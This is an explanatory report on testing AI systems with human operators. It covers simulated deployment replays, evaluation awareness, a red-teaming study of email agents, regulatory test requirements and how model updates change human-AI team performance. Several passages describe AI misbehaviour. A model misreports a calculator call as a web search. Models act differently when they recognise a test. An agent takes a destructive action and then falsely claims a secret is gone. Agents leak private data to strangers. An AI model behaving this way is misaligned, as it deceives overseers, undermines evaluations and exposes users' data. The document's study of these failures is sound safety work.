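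Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the full results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tested whether the method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%). OpenAI's standard test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right seven times (54%). In at least two of its six misses, the standard test predicted no change because neither the old nor the new model had produced any extremist content in it.

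The advantage looks real, but it rests on only 13 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the 92% runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. The method was also less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcome, the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and relatively little to changes in what users asked.

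Inaccurate rates matter less when testers only need situations to show people. The researchers report that auditing simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Testers could have shown users some of these replies and asked whether the assistant had really searched the web.

Replay alone cannot settle that question because nobody reads the new reply. Suppose a user asked about the dose of a medicine. The old model asked for the patient's weight, and the user gave it in the next message. If the new model names a dose immediately, that recorded message no longer fits the conversation. The record cannot show whether the user would have trusted the dose, questioned it or checked it with a pharmacist.

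OpenAI's method therefore stops after a single reply. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve its estimates of how often the model misbehaves, but those estimates do not measure how often people notice. Testers could continue the conversation by having another model play the user, with the same risks as using a simulated pilot.

Replays are harder when the model can act, for example by changing files. If an unreleased model worked on live systems, it could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. Another model tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model received the original session, the code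 and other records, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### When a model recognises a test

Pilots who expect an emergency respond better than pilots who don't, and a similar problem can occur with language models. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in each traditional test. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

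If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, it may pass every test and still misbehave in service. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility while it works, so the researchers also examined the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. In tests of whether it would scheme against its developers, 26.8% of these texts mentioned a possible evaluation, compared with 0.018% in real use. A monitoring program also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in the replays. This supports the concern, though it depends on one model's interpretation of another's written reasoning.

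Automated search may make the problem worse. A program rewarded for finding failures tends to try increasingly unusual inputs, which look more like tests. If the model behaves well because an input looks like a test, the program drops a line of questioning that would have led to failures with ordinary users. Testers can reduce this risk by starting from real conversations and changing them as little as possible. The climb predictor would not need this precaution because it only makes a prediction from measurements, although it may still respond to flaws in the simulated data.

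### Probing without a script

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had people do the searching. They set up AI agents (language models that can carry out tasks) with email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail in any way they could think of. The paper documents 11 cases.

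In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a made-up password in confidence and later asked it to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept insisting, and it eventually offered to reset its whole email account. With her approval, it wiped its local email setup and claimed that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the agent's email software.

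This was an automation surprise for the owner. A search program would have found it only if someone had thought to define the loss of the email software as a failure. Replaying old conversations could not have produced it, because each of the researcher's messages depended on the agent's previous answer.

Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly. When he asked for the whole email instead, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. In a third case, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

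Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, and one example of each is enough to show this. They did not try to estimate how common the failures are. The participants were experts trying to cause trouble, and some attacks failed, such as a request for help faking an email's sender. The participants mostly acted as outsiders, so the study shows little about how well owners supervise their agents.

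Testers could start a search from such discoveries. Once a person has found that an agent withholds a number but forwards the email that contains it, a program can write thousands of similar requests and count how often each wording causes a leak. Owners could then supervise an agent that receives a few of these requests among ordinary messages, while testers measure how many leaks the owners notice.

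### What the search cannot return

A search cannot find conditions that the simulator does not contain. In the ACAS X experiments, the sensors had no noise, so the program could not find near collisions caused by noisy measurements. A climb simulator that does not model ice will never show that the network fails with ice on the wings. Old conversations likewise do not show how people will use a feature added later.

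Some failures can occur in the simulator but are too rare for random sampling to find reliably. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Adaptive stress testing reaches rarer events because it directs the search towards them, but *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* points out that such searches do not necessarily cover every scenario and therefore give no guarantee.

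A search also misses failures that its definition of failure does not cover. A program that looks for near collisions between aircraft will not report the kind of low-altitude descent order that pilots refused in the ACAS Xr tests if the other aircraft stays clear. The definition used for the climb predictor covers only late signals, so the search would miss a network that changed mode needlessly on every second flight.

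Testers can let pilots fly some sessions freely, without any situations from the search. If an unnecessary mode change surprises a pilot, the testers can add it to the definition the search uses and run the search again. But if the change seems reasonable to the pilot, the testers won't find it through either the search or the session.

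## When do the rules require a test with operators, and when must it be repeated?

Regulators in most fields want evidence that people can operate a system safely. They differ on whether ordinary operators must take part, whether the test must use the finished component, and what result is good enough. They also differ on when developers must repeat the test, which matters more for learned components because developers can retrain them every few weeks.

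### What the rules require

| Field and rule | Who takes part | Must the actual component be present? | What counts as passing | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners: section 25.1302 of the US and European certification rules | Trained crew members, if the manufacturer shows compliance by trial | Yes in formal tests, no in earlier evaluations | The authority accepts that a trained crew can do its tasks safely and manage its errors | Yes, but the methods are guidance |
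| Medical devices: FDA guidance on human factors | Members of each user group, not employees | Yes, with the final user interface | No serious risk from use errors remains that a better design could reduce | No, but US quality rules require design validation |
| Cars: UN Regulations 157 and 171 | Professional testers | Yes, in the vehicle | The vehicle passes set tests and the manufacturer passes an audit | Yes, in countries that apply them |
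| Nuclear control rooms: NUREG-0711 | Crews like those that will run the plant | The finished design, in a full simulator | Crews meet criteria set in advance | No, it guides the regulator's reviewers |
| US weapons: the law on operational testing | Typical military users | Yes, in the field | No fixed score; the test must be complete | Yes, for major programmes |
| High-risk AI in the EU: AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Not stated | Yes, before sale | Measures and thresholds that the provider sets in advance | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

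The binding texts are mostly vague about operators, with US defence law the main exception. The most detailed descriptions of a good test are in non-binding guidance. This guidance has more influence than its legal status suggests, because a developer who ignores it must still convince the same regulator another way.

Section 25.1302 comes closest to a rule against automation surprises. It requires the behaviour of cockpit equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous" wherever this matters for operating the aircraft. Crews must be able to intervene and, as far as practicable, manage the errors that people can be expected to make. A manufacturer may show compliance through a design description, a comparison with an approved system, an analysis, an evaluation or a test. For the altitude capture on the MD-88, an analysis of the automation's rules could have provided much of the evidence. A learned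 component has no complete set of rules to analyse, so a manufacturer would probably have to rely more on trials with pilots.

After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA often lets a manufacturer's own staff make certification findings on its behalf. Under the act, the FAA may not delegate findings on a new critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. These changes address the secrecy around MCAS and the unchecked assumptions behind its hazard rating, but they do not specify how many airline crews a manufacturer must test.

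In November 2025, the European agency EASA published its first detailed proposals on trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and include provisions on human factors. Manufacturers do not have to follow them until EASA adopts a final text.

For medical devices, the FDA's guidance on human factors recommends testing the final interface design in a realistic setting, with participants who represent the real users. The legal duty is much less detailed. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate a design on representative products. A company could in principle meet this duty without following the guidance, but it would have to explain to the FDA why its method was as good.

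In the UN rules for cars, Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road until the car asks for help. Approved organisations test the vehicle on tracks and public roads and audit the manufacturer's safety work. Neither regulation requires a sample of ordinary drivers. Like Boeing's test pilots, the testers have the advantage of knowing what the vehicle is supposed to do. The carmakers' voluntary code, with its convention of 20 drivers, partly fills this gap. The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan apply the UN regulations, but the United States does not. A UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it for a vote that June.

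NUREG-0711, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to review control rooms, describes the most complete test in the table. Crews run the finished design in a simulator that reproduces the whole control room, in normal operation and in accidents, with both the smallest and the largest permitted staff. The crews should not include anyone who worked on the design. If a crew fails a criterion that the applicant set for passing, the applicant must resolve the problem before the design counts as validated. Boeing's team had no such agreement in advance in 2012. The document may soon change, because an executive order of May 2025 gave the commission 18 months to rewrite its regulations and guidance.

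The EU AI Act applies across many fields, which partly explains why it contains so little detail. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before sale against predefined measures and thresholds. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes detecting unexpected performance, remaining aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping the system. Neither article explicitly requires a test with operators, though it is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate all this without watching people use the system.

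These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. For aircraft and cars, the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to those sectors' own rules.

### US defence: a firm duty and a smaller office

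The U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". Under the section *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete. Programmes can use computer simulation to prepare for this test but not to replace it. The law does not require a good result, so a programme can receive a critical report and still go into full production if the Pentagon and Congress accept the shortcomings.

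The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds requirements for AI. Testers must evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including the people who work with it. Among other things, they must assess how well users can predict what the system will do, even when it performs outside its expected range, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. This is close to a requirement to look for automation surprises. The manual also requires a set of test data that the developers never see, and allows this set to contain misleading or erroneous inputs.

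The manual focuses on models trained on labelled examples and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. Its detailed procedures therefore do not cover an assistant built on a language model, but the general law on operational testing still applies if the assistant is part of a major programme. A separate Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. An update to this directive was pending in 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

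The Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) checks whether the armed services follow these rules. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which opposes the cuts, authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The letter cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, but the breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. On either starting figure, the office has regained some posts but is still down by about half or more.

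The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Even so, GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on the Pentagon's fast route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff warned GAO that the services might use fast routes to avoid operational tests.

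GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not report a particular weapon with a fault that the testing office would have caught at its former size. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, and outsiders now have less information to search. The office's annual reports had been public for years, but by late August 2026 only holders of a Defense Department access card could read them (Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Warren and her co-author, Representative Donald Norcross, want public access restored. A defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

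### How a better model can make the team worse

All these rules rely on the system staying much the same after the test. If it has a learned component, even an improvement can invalidate the test results. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens. People who use a model for some time learn where it tends to fail, and they check it there. An update can remove those errors and introduce new ones where users don't check.

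Suppose a model rates 1,000 patients as high or low risk, and 200 of them are on dialysis. The old model is right about all the other patients but about only half of those on dialysis. The nurses have learned this. They accept the model's rating for most patients and judge the dialysis patients themselves, which they do correctly 90% of the time. The developers then consider two updates:

| Correct ratings | Old model | More accurate update | Compatible update |
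|---|---|---|---|
| 800 patients not on dialysis, model alone | 800 | 750 | 800 |
| 200 patients on dialysis, model alone | 100 | 190 | 120 |
| All 1,000 patients, model alone | 900 | 940 | 920 |
| All 1,000 patients, nurses with their old habits | 980 | 930 | 980 |

The update raises the model's accuracy from 90% to 94% but lowers joint performance from 98% to 93%. The nurses still rate the dialysis patients by hand, so they gain nothing from the model's improvement on those patients, and they accept 50 new errors among the others.

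More time with the new model would not by itself bring the nurses back to 98%. If they noticed that it had become good with dialysis patients and accepted all its ratings, they would reach 94%. To do better, they would have to find out what the 50 new errors had in common. They had reached 98% with the old model, although it was worse, because its errors followed a pattern that a busy nurse could remember.

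Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model got right.

The compatible update keeps all 900 correct ratings, so it scores 100%. If the more accurate update's ten dialysis errors all involve patients whom the old model also got wrong, it keeps 850 of the 900 and scores 94.4%. Developers can calculate the score from stored data without any operators, but it gives every new error the same weight, whether or not a nurse would catch it.

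In the researchers' experiments, updates that made the AI more accurate could reduce the performance of people working with it. Ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates, so the researchers proposed an extra penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. A larger penalty makes the new model more compatible but may make it somewhat less accurate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people rely on what they learned from working with the old model. A new hospital with no experience of the old model should choose the version with which its staff and the AI perform best together.

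### Newer evidence on changing models

In *HINT* (2022), Chen, Schnabel and colleagues studied what happens when an AI feature gets better or worse while people use it. They recruited 400 online workers and used data from 313. Each worker did six short sessions with an email program, two without AI and four with it. One feature marked emails that mentioned an event, such as a meeting. The other ranked search results. The researchers controlled how good each feature was and changed the quality of some of them halfway through the four AI sessions.

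People's use and ratings of the search feature rose and fell with its quality. They reacted when the event feature got worse but not when it got better. One participant wrote, "It was wrong so often I just ignored it." Chen and colleagues suggest that a good search result is obvious because the right email appears at the top, whereas people who have stopped trusting the event markers no longer look at them closely enough to see an improvement.

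Unlike the dialysis example, the experiment changed how many errors the AI made, not where it made them. It adds a second way for an improvement to fail. Developers may repair a poor model and find that joint performance barely changes, because its users stopped relying on it months ago. A test with new participants would miss this, so to measure an update's effect on existing users, testers need people who have used the old version.

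Another comparison supports the idea that a predictable AI is easier to work with. One version of the search feature ranked the right email first in some searches and about tenth in others, while the other ranked it about third every time. The variable version scored better on the researchers' average measure of ranking quality, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen it. But its users opened more emails to find the right one, and both groups were about equally accurate.

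The workers were novices doing short, artificial tasks, which limits what the results show about nurses or pilots. The chess players also needed time to adjust when the advice they received suddenly got worse, so people were slow to adapt to a change in the AI in two quite different tasks. Neither experiment tested professionals over months.

A test result can stop being valid even if the model stays the same. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a mined area while a drone scanned the roads ahead. They varied who classified the drone's footage and who chose the route. In one arrangement, a human had to approve the AI's decision, and in another the human could veto it but did not have to act. Changing only the human's role significantly changed the results. Using a larger map with the same density of mines also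 significantly changed them, including how well some arrangements did compared with others.

This simulation modeled humans with simple rules, such as trust that grows with each correct decision and drops after a mine explodes, so the results cannot show how soldiers would perform. They do give a reason to test again when a hospital or an army unit changes who approves what, even if the software has not changed.

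### Operators change as well

A test result can also become out of date because operators grow to trust the system and become complacent. Suppose a model gives nurses 10,000 ratings a year and 100 of them are wrong. During the test before deployment, the nurses check 40% of the ratings and recognise 90% of the errors they check, so they would catch 36 errors a year. A year later, they check only 10% of the ratings and catch nine. The model is as accurate as before, but the number of errors the nurses miss has risen from 64 to 91 a year.

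More experience can also help, as it did with some tasks in the 737-300 experiment. A repeat test may show that a problem is gone, which would justify removing a warning or shortening a course. Testers cannot tell in advance which effect will be stronger.

Skills may also fade when a machine does the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied bowel examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, the centres had become more dependent on the AI than any test before its introduction could have shown.

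This affects the comparison with unaided operators in Joint Activity Testing. If testers reuse the unaided curve from three years ago, they will overestimate how well people would cope when the AI fails. They need to measure it again with people who have been using the AI. The AI may then look more helpful than before only because those people have become worse at working without it.

### What triggers a new test

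Most rules tie a new test to a change in the product. When a manufacturer modifies a medical device, the FDA's guidance recommends a new risk analysis of everything the change affects, directly or indirectly. If the analysis shows that another test with users is needed, the manufacturer can limit it to the affected tasks. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". UN rules require carmakers to determine whether a software update affects a vehicle's approved properties.

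The dialysis example shows how an update could be released without a repeat test with operators. The screen, the nurses' tasks and the model's purpose stay the same, and the model becomes more accurate. A risk analysis of changes to the interface would find none. To catch the problem, the manufacturer would have to treat the pattern of the model's errors as part of what users interact with.

The Pentagon's manual goes further than most rules by requiring programme managers to define criteria that will trigger new operational tests after a system enters service, and to plan how they will monitor changes in its design or environment. This responds to a gap in earlier practice. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that the Pentagon had no system for periodically checking whether its AI still suited current conditions. For example, a model trained to find targets in images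 of one region may do badly in another. The committee also recommended asking users for feedback after software updates.

None of these provisions lists operators' growing trust or fading skill as a reason for a new test. Airline pilots have to show their skills in a simulator at regular intervals, which deals with part of the problem, but most nurses and drivers have no comparable check. The simulator checks test the pilots, but they could also provide evidence about the automation if airlines recorded which surprises keep occurring and sent the records to the manufacturer.

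### Repeat tests in practice

Software developers routinely rerun a fixed set of tests after each change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. Testers can do the same with operators by running the same scenarios on every version of the system. This keeps results comparable over time, but operators may remember the scenarios. To avoid this, testers can recruit new operators or prepare several variants of each scenario, with different patients but the same underlying problem.

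Developers may also tune a model to a fixed test set, deliberately or not, until good results on it are weak evidence of performance elsewhere. The Pentagon's manual addresses this with the test data that developers never see, and suggests making that data more comprehensive over time. Testers of joint human-AI performance could likewise keep a core of old scenarios for comparison and add new ones from recent incidents and automated searches.

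HINT, the framework that Chen and colleagues built for their experiment, was an early attempt to make such tests routine. A developer supplies a working prototype, a task with known answers and a plan for how the AI will change between sessions. HINT recruits online workers, records what they do and surveys them after each session about effort, trust and whether they understand when the AI performs well. It then reports the joint performance of the workers and the AI alongside the AI's own accuracy.

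In the initial sessions without AI, two groups who were about to test different versions of the event feature already differed in accuracy. Without these sessions, the researchers might have attributed the difference to the AI. They suspect that recruiting for several tests at once had used up the supply of attentive workers.

Chen and colleagues showed reports from the framework to 13 designers, engineers and programme managers at a large software company. Nine said they would use it for their own features. The others doubted that it would fit how they worked or that a test task could capture enough of a real user's situation. One worked on a recommendation service that depends heavily on each user's personal history, which a stranger recruited online does not have.

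American manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can agree on changes with the FDA in advance. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

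Such a plan is a good place for a rule about when operators must test an update. The manufacturer of the patient dashboard could commit to comparing every retrained model with the old one on the same stored cases. If the new model gets more than 1% of the previously correct cases wrong, nurses who know the old version must test it before release. The more accurate update in the example would exceed this limit, at 5.6%, and the compatible one would not. The nurses would not need to review all 1,000 patients, because the comparison would already have identified the 50 new errors. The testers could mix a sample of these errors with ordinary cases and see how many the nurses catch. The 1% limit is an illustration, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own figure.

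Monitoring in service can show when an unscheduled test is needed. Regulation 171 and the AI Act both require manufacturers or providers to monitor how their systems perform in use. The Pentagon's manual calls for testers to document unexpected outcomes, help detect changes in the data early and help keep it possible to return to an earlier version. The National Academies committee suggested a repository where users and supervisors record erroneous, unusual or unexpected behaviour. Like NASA's collection of pilots' reports, it would omit anything that nobody noticed or reported.

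Developers can supplement the reports with measurements that do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. If nurses overrode 8% of the model's ratings last year and override 2% now, either the model has improved or the nurses have stopped checking. Comparing past ratings with what happened to the patients would help show which.

### Cost and delay

The argument for making repeat tests mandatory is that developers save time by releasing an update untested, while the nurses and their patients suffer any harm that results. Developers can also justify skipping the test because the model's own score has gone up. The harm would show up only in the joint performance of the nurses and the model, which nobody measures unless required to.

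The cost of a test varies widely with who takes part. Chen and colleagues paid each online worker five dollars plus a bonus of up to 50 cents per session. At that rate, a test with 50 people costs at most $400, excluding the platform's fees and the work of preparing the task. Pilots or intensive care nurses cost far more and have to leave their normal duties. A programme manager in the interviews said the team had to weigh the cost of human testing against the hours spent building the system.

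Much of the expense of a first test goes into scenarios, recruitment and measures that testers can use again. Involving operators before the design is final may also save money. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends placing military operators with developers early because later design changes cost more. The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) likewise calls early tests of how people and machines work together critical to avoiding costly rework. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that a test after every update would pay for itself.

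Delaying an update can also do harm. Suppose that nine out of ten updates to a device work as intended, and that each of those prevents three injuries a month. If a test takes two months, testing ten updates delays nine good ones and allows 54 injuries they would have prevented. The tests are then worthwhile only if the one bad update would have caused more than 54 injuries before somebody noticed and withdrew it. If the test takes a week, the delay allows only about six injuries. The argument for mandatory tests is therefore much stronger when scenarios and participants are ready before the update is.

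Requiring the same test after every change would also discourage developers from releasing updates, including useful ones. It would be more practical to require the automated comparison every time, since it needs no operators, and a test with people when the comparison finds many new errors or the operators' role changes. Tests at fixed intervals would still be needed to detect whether operators are trusting the system more or losing skill, because comparing models can't show either.

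Urgent fixes need an exception. If a model has started to miss heart attacks, a hospital should not have to wait for 15 nurses to become available for a test. The manufacturer could release the fix to a few wards first, tell the staff which ratings are likely to change, and run the test while the wards can still switch back to the old version.
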